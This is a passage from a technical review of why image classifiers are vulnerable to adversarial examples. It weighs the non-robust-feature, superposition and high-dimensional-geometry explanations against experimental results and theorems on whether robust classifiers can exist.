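| Random noise | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Perturbations made for network A caused network C to misclassify 43% of the digits, although the two networks shared no training digits. Noise of the same size caused errors on only 2.7%.

The networks fail in similar directions, and something that both halves of the data have in common must cause this. If the first view explained everything, the accidental gaps would lie in different places in different networks. The pocket in network B had 2^3,072 possible places, one for each way of raising or lowering 3,072 values, so a perturbation made for one network would affect another about as much as noise does.

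Non-robust features would do this, but so would the bias of gradient descent. In the theorem by Vardi and colleagues, the direction of the perturbation is a useful, non-robust feature, because it predicts the label of every training input and a short step along it reverses the prediction. The second and third views therefore overlap. The data contain many weak patterns that predict the label, and gradient descent adds them up.

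Ilyas and colleagues provide more specific evidence for the third view. They trained five kinds of network on the altered images labelled with the next class. The kinds that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples, as we would expect if the same features caused both effects.

### The discussion in Distill

In August 2019, the online journal Distill published six comments on these experiments, along with replies. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduces the comments and replies.

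One comment, *Robust Feature Leakage*, points out that random labels could still let a new network learn a little from robust features. In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a robust feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can shift it by 0.1. Among images with the random label "cat", half are cats at 1.1 and half are dogs at −0.9, so the average is 0.1. Among those labelled "dog", it is −0.1. The 63.3% may partly reflect this difference. In the other version of the experiment, every image labelled "cat" would be a dog at −0.9. The robust feature would then point to the wrong answer, so leakage of this kind can't explain the 43.7%.

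The definitions are also too broad. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes features that combine a useful, robust part with a useless, fragile one. For example, a feature could add a measure of cat shape to the brightness of some pixels that are black in every real picture. The sum predicts the label and an attack can reverse it, so it counts as useful and non-robust, even though the fragile part contains no information about the label. Engstrom and colleagues accept this, but reply that attacks on such a feature would change only the useless part. A network trained on the altered images would then learn to associate the cat's shape with the wrong labels, which isn't what happened.

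Eric Wallace suggested that the new network may simply copy the old one through its labels, which is called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network can't be copying the old one's weights. It could still be copying the old one's features, but they say this is what they had hypothesized. Copying those features would help the new network classify ordinary photographs only if the features were useful for that task.

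### Adversarial examples without useful features

The strongest counterexample comes from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He searched for images that fool one network but not ten others trained on the same data, by minimising

loss of the attacked network on the wrong label + average loss of the ten others on the right label.

He then tested the images on a newly trained network that had played no part in the search. He also repeated the relabelling experiment with them, using the next class as the label. For an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

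| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a new network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the images: correct answers | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the images: next class on the list | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's images fool the attacked network almost every time, but they rarely fool other networks, and a new network trained on them learns almost nothing about the correct labels. So most images have adversarial examples within the usual size limit that don't depend on shared, useful features. This supports the first view. The images may still contain some useful features, because the second part of the loss rewards changes that make a cat look more like a cat to the ten other networks.

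The column for ordinary PGD also makes the original result look less dramatic. Here the new network gave the next class more often than the correct one, whereas in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues it gave the correct class more often. Useful features are present in both cases, but how much a network relies on them seems to depend on the attack and the training.

Nakkiran also built a dataset that has no fragile features in any ordinary sense. The pictures are almost entirely black or white, with slight pixel noise and 10% wrong labels. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per value. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, and it then failed on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01 per value. The network was robust after one pass through the data and became fragile while fitting the wrong labels.

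Engstrom and colleagues reply that they claim only some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing overfitting and similar faults won't be enough to eliminate them. They add that Nakkiran's images don't transfer to other models and that training on them doesn't teach a model useful features, which fits their explanation of transfer. This defence is reasonable, but it limits the third view to the adversarial examples that standard attacks find.

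### Are the features useful outside classification?

Li and colleagues argue that a truly useful feature should also help networks trained in other ways. They tested three methods that learn from images without labels. The first compares altered versions of the same picture, as MoCo does, the second fills in missing patches, and the third removes added noise. They used each method to train networks on the robust and non-robust datasets, then trained a linear classifier on the embeddings using the labels. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy they got when the network was trained on the original images.

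On CIFAR-10, the worst ratio over all methods, including ordinary classification, was 0.791 for the robust dataset but only 0.307 for the non-robust one. On Tiny ImageNet, the non-robust dataset gave 0.645 with ordinary classification and 0.141 with the noise-removal method. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different architectures trained as classifiers, but poorly between networks with the same architecture trained by different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one learning method.

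This narrows the third view but doesn't refute it. The non-robust images mostly look like the random images they started from, and there is little reason for a method that never uses labels to keep a faint pattern that mainly helps predict them. The pattern can still be useful for classification, which is all the definition requires. Li and colleagues also didn't test the altered images from the relabelling experiment. Their results do show that the data alone don't determine which fragile features a network learns.

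### More features than dimensions

A related proposal is that the features may be sound, but the network stores them in a way that lets them interfere. For example, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet computes 1,000 class scores from a 512-dimensional embedding, so the 1,000 class directions can't all be perpendicular. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

Suppose the embedding is a sum of feature directions vᵢ of length 1, each multiplied by the strength aᵢ of that feature in the picture. The network measures feature j by taking the product of vⱼ with the embedding:

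vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), with the sum over every i other than j

The sum is interference from the other features. It usually stays small because most features are absent from any one picture. But suppose the "deer" direction has an overlap of 0.05 with each of 1,000 other directions, whose features need not be related to deer. An attacker who raises each of those features by 0.02 adds 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1 to the deer measurement, as much as a real deer might.

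*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that, as superposition developed, small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, but it makes only cautious claims about whether this matters in real networks. Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* by training small networks to compress 100 features into 20 values and reconstruct them. When features appeared more rarely in the data, the networks stored more of them, and vulnerability generally increased. Adversarial training had the opposite effect, and in the example they show, it roughly halved the average interference between features.

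Gorton and Lewis then examined ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. They could not measure superposition directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild an embedding from a few directions in a long list. The embeddings of adversarially trained networks were easier to rebuild, which suggests less superposition. PGD raised the average number of active directions in the last stage from 126 to 351.

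These results fit the proposal but have other possible explanations. An adversarially trained network that had stopped using non-robust features would also have fewer features to rebuild, and an autoencoder may need more directions for any unusual input. Settling the question would require changing the amount of superposition in a real network and measuring the effect on robustness. Gorton and Lewis say they had no way to do this.

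Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a paper published at a 2026 conference, controlled superposition by forcing networks to compress their embeddings. In their simplest task, each class has its own input values and the correct label is the class with the largest total. They could therefore check that an attack hadn't changed the correct answer. The network is linear, with h = Wₑx, and moving an input from class j to class k requires raising

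(wₖ − wⱼ) · Wₑδ.

For a perturbation of fixed length, the best direction is Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ). If the class directions were perpendicular, the perturbation would change only the inputs for classes j and k. With superposition, it also changes the inputs for other classes, in proportion to how much their directions overlap with wₖ − wⱼ.

The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, compared with about 0 for random directions. An attack that follows the gradient of a linear network should find the best direction whether or not the features overlap, so this match is less informative than the transfer rates between networks. Attacks transferred 98% of the time between networks that arranged their features alike, but only 5% of the time when the arrangements differed.

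Stevinson and colleagues also report the predicted patterns in attacks on vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, to which they added a narrow layer before the class scores. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but isn't necessary for them.

### Which inputs are neighbours?

Two inputs that are close in pixel distance can be far apart in the features that matter for the task. Ilyas and colleagues show this with two classes whose inputs follow bell-shaped distributions of the same shape, centred at μ and −μ. If Σ describes how much the inputs vary in each direction, the most accurate classifier uses the sign of

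xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ.

Dividing by Σ gives more weight to directions in which the inputs vary little. Suppose the input has two coordinates. Depending on the class, the first is centred at 1 or −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second at 0.05 or −0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The weights are then 1 and 125, and the score at the centre of the first class is 1 + 6.25 = 7.25. Subtracting 0.1 from the first coordinate lowers the score to 7.15, but subtracting 0.1 from the second lowers it to −5.25 and reverses the predicted label.

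Both changes have the same Euclidean length, but the first is 0.1 standard deviations and the second is 5, enough to move the second coordinate from the centre of one class to the centre of the other. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total variance, this classifier is least vulnerable when the inputs vary equally in every direction, which makes distance in standard deviations proportional to Euclidean distance.

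In this model, adversarial training makes the classifier treat the second coordinate as noisier than it is. If it treated the standard deviation as about 0.2, the score would still be positive after the same attack, at about 0.9. But its accuracy on unaltered inputs would fall from 99.6% to about 86%, because it would make little use of the more reliable coordinate.

Keeping all the points in an ε-ball together can therefore mean ignoring information that predicts the label. But the data's own distances aren't necessarily the right ones, because people still call the altered photograph a cat. A training method needs information about which changes people consider irrelevant, and ordinary training examples don't fully provide it. Even a better measure of distance between pictures wouldn't remove adversarial examples like Nakkiran's, which come from faults in a particular network.

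## Fourth view: in high dimensions every class region is close to every image

On the fourth view, networks are fragile because an attacker can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once. A short step can therefore move almost any image into the region that the network assigns to another class, where the image's embedding resembles that class's embeddings.

### Small changes that add up

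Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a single linear score, w · x. A perturbation η changes the score by w · η. If no value may change by more than ε, the attacker does best by raising every value with a positive weight by ε and lowering every value with a negative weight by ε. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score then rises by

ε · m · n.

The largest change to any one value is ε regardless of the number of inputs, n, but the effect on the score grows in proportion to n. With 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, the score rises by about 96m.

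Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. Suppose all the weights have size m and each value moves up or down by 8/255 at random. Most of the effects cancel, so the score typically moves by only 8/255 × √3,072 × m, or about 1.7m. The attack moves it about 55 times as far. This would explain why noise hardly disturbed the clusters that Su and colleagues studied, while attacks moved images from one cluster to another.

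This view also explains why training on noisy images is a poor defence. On MNIST, single-step adversarial examples that changed each pixel by at most 0.25 fooled an ordinary network 89.4% of the time. The rate was 86.2% or 90.4% after training with random noise of that size, depending on the kind of noise, and 17.9% after adversarial training.

The effect occurs even without a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the same attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

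### How linear are deep networks?

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that many deep networks, though nonlinear, are close enough to linear because designers choose components that behave linearly over wide ranges to make training easier. When they moved a picture of a 4 further and further in the attack direction, the class scores followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels persisted over long stretches. This suggests that adversarial examples fill broad regions instead of the small pockets that Szegedy and colleagues described.

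They also suggest that adversarial examples transfer because different networks resemble the same linear classifier. They tested a linear classifier on adversarial examples made for a deep network. When both models were wrong, they gave the same label 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% when the linear classifier was replaced with a network that responds only to inputs near certain stored patterns.

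Linearity can't be the whole explanation, though. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that attacks with many steps, such as PGD, work better than single-step attacks. In a linear network the gradient would be the same everywhere, so a single step would be the best attack. Sabour and colleagues also found that a linear approximation of their network couldn't reproduce the large movements of its embedding.

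Another objection, from *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018), is that adversarial examples exist when the decision boundary lies close to the data, whatever the dimension of the images. In the paper's first example, each image consists of only two values. Infinitely many straight lines separate the two classes, and some pass much closer to the images than others.

Adding inputs makes a classifier more fragile only if the weights don't shrink in proportion. Suppose we enlarge a picture by replacing each pixel with a 2 × 2 block of copies, so that n rises from 3,072 to 12,288. A classifier with a quarter of the original weight on each copy gives each enlarged picture the same score as the original. The strongest attack within 8/255 also changes the score by the same amount as before, because 8/255 × 12,288 × m/4 is about 96m.

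### A rare region can still be close

The same arithmetic shows how a class region can be tiny and yet close to nearly every image. Consider all possible CIFAR-10-sized images with values between 0 and 1, most of which look like noise. Each image gets a score, which is the sum of its 3,072 values after each is given a fixed plus or minus sign. Over random images, this score has a standard deviation of √(3,072/12) = 16. If a class region contains only the highest-scoring one in a million images, its threshold is about 76 above the average score.

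An attacker can raise the score of a typical random image by 76 if they change each value by 76/3,072, or about 6.3 of the 255 brightness steps. That is within the usual limit of 8 steps. The perturbation has a Euclidean length of about 1.4, while two random images are typically 22.6 apart. Ten classes could each have such a region, with a different pattern of signs, and a typical random image would be close to all of them.

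Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure, and several theorems use it to show that adversarial examples are unavoidable under certain assumptions. But photographs are very different from random images, so we still need to find out where real networks' class regions lie.

### The images a network confidently assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure these regions directly. For a class c, they consider every possible image to which the network gives that class with a probability above 0.9:

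{x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9}

Here D is the number of values in an image. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold, and "confident region" will do as a shorter name. It is far too large to list, so they sample it:

1. Start from an image of random noise, with every value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Take a step along the gradient that raises the probability of class c, and clip any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1.
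3. Repeat the second step until the probability exceeds 0.9.

For standard networks, the resulting images still look like noise. Goodfellow and colleagues had already found, without any search, that a CIFAR-10 network assigned 93.4% of 1,000 pure-noise images to some class with a probability above one half.

Salvatore and colleagues then estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λⱼ of the samples along their principal directions:

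participation ratio = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

The ratio is 10 if the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, and 3,072 if they vary equally in all 3,072 directions.

The second estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a set of dimension d, the chance that the second distance is more than μ times the first is μ⁻ᵈ. The median ratio is therefore 2 in one dimension, 1.035 in 20 and 1.0014 in 500. In high dimensions the estimate is too low without an enormous number of samples, so Salvatore and colleagues treat it as a lower bound.

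These are the participation ratios:

| Network | Values per image | Confident region | Natural images of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

The CIFAR-10 network classified 94.78% of clean test images correctly and none under attack. The nearest-neighbour estimate was at least 500 for its confident regions and about 20 for natural images.

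The pattern extends beyond ordinary classifiers to CLIP, an OpenAI model that embeds pictures and captions in the same space and learned from captions instead of a fixed list of classes. A caption's confident region contains every image whose embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with the caption's. The nearest-neighbour estimate was at least 3,450, compared with about 45 for natural images. A caption of random letters, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg", gave much the same results as "a photo of a bedroom".

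The CLIP threshold of 0.6 is very strict. A typical photograph of a cat has a similarity of only about 0.3 with the caption "an image of a cat", and white noise has a similarity of about 0.25. The table therefore compares CLIP's region with photographs that mostly lie outside it.

### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model to work out why a high-dimensional region would be close to every image. They treat the region as a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, and choose an image x and the ellipsoid's centre at random. Each coordinate of the difference between x and the centre has mean 0 and variance 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6.

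The ellipsoid has no width in D − d directions, so nothing in those directions brings it closer to x, and they add (D − d)/6 to the squared distance. In the other d directions, x is about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers part of this distance. If R is the root mean square of its radii, the expected squared distance is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

With D = 3,072, the first term is about 510 when d = 10 and zero when d = 3,072. In a simulation with radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. For comparison, the expected squared distance between two random images is 512.

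The formula is only a rough guide. With these radii, it gives about 11 at full dimension instead of 50 because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is four times the length of the longest perturbation within 8/255.

More importantly, the result depends heavily on the radii. If they all equal 1, the formula gives about 468 at full dimension, not much less than for an ellipsoid with ten dimensions. So a region can extend in every direction and still be far from nearly every image if it is narrow.

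### Eighteen networks

If wide, high-dimensional regions cause fragility, more robust networks should have regions of lower dimension. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, whose accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 0% to over 70%. The estimated dimension clearly fell as robust accuracy rose. Regions of lower dimension were also farther from random noise. Their squared distance from it reached about 600, while the distance for the regions of highest dimension was almost zero. Several ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

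Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, compared with about 10 for natural images. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the ratio was 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses, and some samples from these regions looked like the animals. Most samples from robust networks still looked like noise, and their main directions of variation matched those of natural images only slightly better than chance.

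Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robustness requires reducing the dimension of class regions towards that of natural images. One of their own networks doesn't fit this neatly. It had a robust accuracy of 43%, yet the participation ratio of its frog region was 3,016, almost the same as in the standard network, which had no robustness. Robustness can therefore increase greatly with little change in the estimated dimension, at least for some classes.

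The two estimates also disagree in places. For the dog region of the network with 71% robust accuracy, the paper lists a nearest-neighbour estimate of 2,138, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of about 150 it gives for the most robust networks.

### What the estimates measure

Strictly speaking, every confident region has all 3,072 dimensions of the image space, however robust the network is. The probability p(c | x) changes continuously with the image, so if it is 0.95 at some image, it stays above 0.9 for every small enough change. The region therefore contains a small 3,072-dimensional ball around that image.

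The set of all images that people call cats also has full dimension, because a person who sees a cat in a photograph will still see one after any invisible change. The figure of about 10 describes how a collection of photographs varies, and photographs are only a small part of that set.

The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread over different directions. For example, a box with ten sides of length 1 and 3,062 sides of length 0.001 has 3,072 dimensions, but its participation ratio is about 10. A drop from 3,060 to 250 means the samples vary mostly in fewer directions, but we can't infer from it how much of the image space the region fills.

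The spread of the samples also depends heavily on where the search begins. For N images of pure noise, the participation ratio is about

1 / (1/D + 1/N).

With D = 3,072 and a million images, this is about 3,063. The standard network's confident regions scored practically the same, about 3,060. The search moved the noise only a little before it met the threshold, so the samples kept their original spread. For images with 150,528 values, a million samples of noise give about 131,000, which is close to the figures for ResNet-50 and CLIP. The large numbers are good evidence that each region has parts close to random noise, but a search that began elsewhere might give a different estimate for the same region.

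*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022) estimates dimension without relying on this spread. It searches random flat slices of the image space for confident images, varying the number of dimensions d in the slice. A surface with k dimensions and a random slice generally meet only if d + k is at least D, so the smallest d at which a slice contains a confident image gives an estimate of k. But most slices with few dimensions miss a small ball, even though the ball has full dimension, so this method also partly measures size.

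The threshold of 0.9 is another problem, because robust networks usually give only 60% to 70% probability to test images that they classify correctly. The search therefore has to push samples much further for a robust network than for a standard one, and a longer search can make the samples lose more of the noise's even spread. With two classes, multiplying all the logits by 2.6 turns a probability of 0.7 into 0.9. This rescaling changes no label, as the first section showed, but it would enlarge the confident region and probably raise its estimated dimension. Some of the trend across the 18 networks may therefore come from differences in confidence. Adjusting the threshold to each network's typical confidence would make the test fairer.

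Most of the distances were measured from noise, but robustness concerns photographs. Salvatore and colleagues therefore also searched for the truck region starting from natural images of other classes. These distances were slightly shorter than those from noise, and the two sets were strongly correlated across networks. This suggests that the distance results also hold for photographs, but the check didn't include the dimension estimates.

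The evidence for the proposed cause is also only correlational. Adversarial training moves class regions away from images of other classes. That alone would make the search longer, and the lower dimension could be a result of robustness rather than its cause. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce the dimension. A stronger test would reduce it without adversarial examples and then measure robust accuracy.

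### Does a larger image make the attack easier?

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes adversarial examples to a different number, the codimension, which is the dimension of the input space minus that of the data. This is the number of directions the data don't use, and it also mattered in the theorems of Melamed and colleagues. A higher-resolution version of the same image has many more unused directions.

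Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested the effect of image resolution. They took photographs of seeds, photographs of food and a set of AI-generated pictures, and shrank each picture to four sizes between 64 and 400 pixels a side. For the generated pictures, the task was to name the program that had made them. They trained 192 networks, using four architectures with and without defences, each on images of one size. For each network, they measured the perturbation size needed to fool it on 90% of the images it normally classified correctly.

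The table shows results for the most robust network at each size. The change per value is a root mean square, in brightness steps out of 255, and the length is Euclidean.

| Task | Change per value, 64 pixels | Change per value, 400 pixels | Length, 64 pixels | Length, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Generated pictures | 2.2 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 1.2 |

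Larger images needed much smaller changes per value, so the attacks were harder to see. Enlargement alone doesn't explain this, because copying every pixel and dividing its weight among the copies leaves the change per value the same. But the total Euclidean length of the perturbation increased in all three tasks, so by that measure the class regions moved farther away, although more slowly than the images grew. In some undefended networks, the length fell instead. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on the generated pictures, it fell from 0.29 to 0.16.

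The number of inputs to the network can't be the only reason. One of the four architectures used CLIP, which always received images resized to 224 × 224 pixels, so its number of inputs never changed. On the undefended food task, the mean squared change needed to fool it still fell by a factor of about 6.5 between the smallest and largest pictures.

The most direct support for the fourth view comes from targeted attacks, which aim for a wrong label chosen in advance. If every class region is close to every image, these attacks should need perturbations not much longer than attacks that accept any wrong label. At 400 pixels, they needed perturbations about 1.5 to 2 times as long on average, and at most about 2.5 times as long for the hardest target class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found no pair of classes for which a targeted attack was practically impossible.

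Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested whether the images of a real class are spread widely over the image space, as the theorems on concentration of measure assume. They fitted a box around each class, with sides along its principal directions. For seeds, the typical side shrank from about 0.45 at 32 pixels to 0.05 at 96 pixels. The box's volume is the product of thousands of sides, so real classes occupy a tiny part of the space, and the theorems give no useful guarantee about them. They leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, from the images or from the networks.

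### The boundary around a single image

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label of each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They then searched for the shortest such perturbation at right angles to the first, and continued until they had 50 perpendicular directions for each image.

Paiton and colleagues found all 50 directions for every image, and the distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next. In an ordinary ResNet-50, moving a distance of 0.5 or less along any one of the first ten directions changed the label of every image. Within a distance of 0.25, the tenth direction still changed about 90% of the labels. They also tried random mixtures of the 50 directions, and the boundary was usually close along those too. They could include only the mixtures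 that reached the boundary before a pixel went out of range, and for the ordinary network this was sometimes as few as 40%.

This is strong evidence against isolated pockets. It is also consistent with noise being harmless, because a random perturbation has only about 13% of its length in any given 50 of the 3,072 directions. But these 50 directions are a small part of the space, and the boundary is closest along them, so they don't show that a class region surrounds the image on all sides.

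Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training made a network more robust and its decision boundary flatter. This seems to conflict with the claim that networks are fragile because they are too linear. But it doesn't rule out the linear account of how small changes add up, because a network with a flat boundary can still have outputs that change slowly with the input.

The comparison also shows that the number of inputs alone does not determine how far the boundary is from the images. The ordinary and adversarially trained networks had the same architecture and the same number of inputs (3,072), but the boundary was much farther away in the adversarially trained one. Training method affected this distance much more than architecture or accuracy on clean images did.

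## Can a classifier be both accurate and locally smooth?

The first two views assume that a network can classify photographs accurately and give the same answer everywhere within ε of each photograph. If no such network is possible, neither the training loss nor gradient descent causes the fragility, and a new loss could only increase robustness by reducing accuracy. Several theorems from 2018 seem to show that fragility is unavoidable, but each assumes something about how the data are spread out, so we have to check whether photographs meet those assumptions.

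### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network on a task where the right answer is known at every point. Each input has 500 values and lies on one of two spheres with the same centre, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the network had to classify inputs by sphere. It had two hidden layers, and after training on 50 million points it made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet PGD restricted to the sphere's surface found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, where two random points are typically 1.41 apart.

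The explanation is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any given equator. With n dimensions, one coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.045 for n = 500. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. To keep those errors as far as possible from everything else, it would have to gather them in a cap around one pole. A cap containing 1% of the sphere starts 2.33 standard deviations from the equator, at a height of about 0.10. A typical point is near the equator, so it is only about 0.10 from an error. For an error rate μ, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

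Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a bell-curve variable exceeds with probability μ. Even an error rate of three in ten million allows an average distance of only 0.22.

The theorem covers only classifiers that make some errors, and this task has a perfect solution. A classifier can measure the length of the input and compare it with 1.15, so that no perturbation shorter than 0.15 changes the answer. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network that can represent such a solution. It rotates the input, adds up the squares of the 500 coordinates, each multiplied by a weight, and compares the total with 1. It classifies every point correctly if every weight is between 0.59 and 1. With fresh examples at every step, training put all the weights in this range. With only a million examples, most of the weights ended up outside it, but the network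 made no errors on 20 million random points because the weights that were too large offset those that were too small. An attacker can upset this balance by moving the input towards the axes with bad weights.

In another run, they started this network from a perfect solution and continued training with cross-entropy. Training lowered the average loss but moved the network away from this robust solution, and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

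Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contains 1% of MNIST digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from a random digit. The errors of an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate lay at an average distance of 1.3. A classifier could therefore make slightly more errors than this network and still keep them about five times as far away.

### Images that fill the cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that also covers perfect classifiers. They consider all images with n values between 0 and 1, and a class c that the classifier assigns to at most half of them. They also assume that the images of class c are nowhere more than U times as densely packed as uniform noise. A random image of that class is then misclassified, or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε, with a probability of at least

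1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

(The paper prints 2π in the exponent, but its more general inequality gives π, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also write it.)

For uniform noise, U is 1, and at the usual perturbation budget of 0.50, at least 85% of the images are vulnerable or misclassified, however good the classifier is. But the result depends heavily on U. If the images of a class are spread evenly over 99% of the range of each of 3,072 values, U is about 26 trillion, and the theorem gives no guarantee for perturbations shorter than about 3. If they cover only half of each range, it gives no guarantee for perturbations shorter than about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random images.

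For the ℓ∞ norm, the guarantee is weak even for uniform noise. Suppose a classifier uses only the first value of each image and labels the image by whether that value is above or below 0.5. An attack that changes each value by at most 8/255 can change the label only if the first value is within 8/255 of 0.5, which is true of about 6% of the images. Shafahi and colleagues note that such examples show their ℓ∞ result is nearly the best possible.

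Shafahi and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10 with MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels. The images have almost the same number of values (3,072 and 3,136), but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They suggest that CIFAR-10 images are more varied and fill more of the space, so the spread of the data matters more than the number of dimensions.

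### Images from a smooth generator

Photographs might fill very little of the cube and still be spread out in some other sense. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a generator turns a list of d random bell-curve numbers into an image. The generator is smooth, so moving the list by some distance moves the image by at most L times that distance. If no class contains more than half of the images, the share whose label changes within a distance η is at least

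1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2).

For η = 2L, this is 83%. If we scale the images so that their typical length is √d, and L is 1, the perturbation is 20% of an image's length for d = 100 but only 2% for d = 10,000.

The altered images also come from the generator, so they are as realistic as the originals. The theorem holds for every classifier, including a person, so it can't show that machines must fail on images that people classify correctly. As Fawzi and colleagues point out, if such small changes don't change people's answers, natural images can't come from a generator that is both very smooth and high-dimensional.

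Fawzi and colleagues estimated the limit for CIFAR-10 with a generator that uses 100 random numbers. For a quarter of the images, an adversarial example must exist within about 10% of the image's length. If that length is 14, as in the section on gradient descent, the distance is 1.4, almost three times the Euclidean budget of 0.50. For the adversarially trained network they tested, the corresponding distance was 0.2% of the image's length, so the theorem allows a network about fifty times as robust.

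They also describe a way to remove fragility in directions that the generator never uses, which is to replace an altered image with the nearest image the generator can produce and classify that instead. The original is itself a generated image, so if the alteration has length s, the nearest generated image is at most s from the altered image and at most 2s from the original. The new classifier therefore withstands any perturbation shorter than half the distance from the original to the nearest generated image with a different label. However, this method requires an accurate generator and a reliable search for the nearest image.

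### How far apart are real classes?

Distances between real images give a more direct test. The first section gave the smallest distance Yang and colleagues found between CIFAR-10 training images with different labels. The table adds their results for test images and three other datasets, all in the ℓ∞ norm. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains some of the ImageNet classes.

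| Dataset | Between training images | Between test and training images | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

They left out a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images. All the remaining distances are more than twice the budget.

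They then prove that a robust classifier exists whenever classes are separated in this way. Let r be half the smallest distance between any two classes. The classifier scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of that class, divided by r, and picks the class with the lowest score.

For an image of class t, the score of class t is 0 and every other score is at least 2, so the gap is at least 2. The local Lipschitz constant L is 1/r, because moving the input changes its distance to a class by at most the length of the move. The guarantee from the first section also holds when the classifier picks the lowest score. The guaranteed radius, gap/(2L), is therefore at least r. For CIFAR-10, L would be about 9.4 if the closest training images were also the closest possible ones.

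This is a good reply to the claim that a classifier can't be both accurate and robust at the usual ℓ∞ budgets. It doesn't settle the Euclidean case, because two images with an ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 could differ in just one value, in which case their Euclidean distance is also 0.212.

### Why existence isn't enough

Yang and colleagues also assigned random labels to the images. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images with different labels were then 0.125 apart, and the closest test and training images with different labels were 0.098 apart, still more than three times the budget. A robust classifier therefore exists for these random labels too, although no one could learn a new image's label from the training images.

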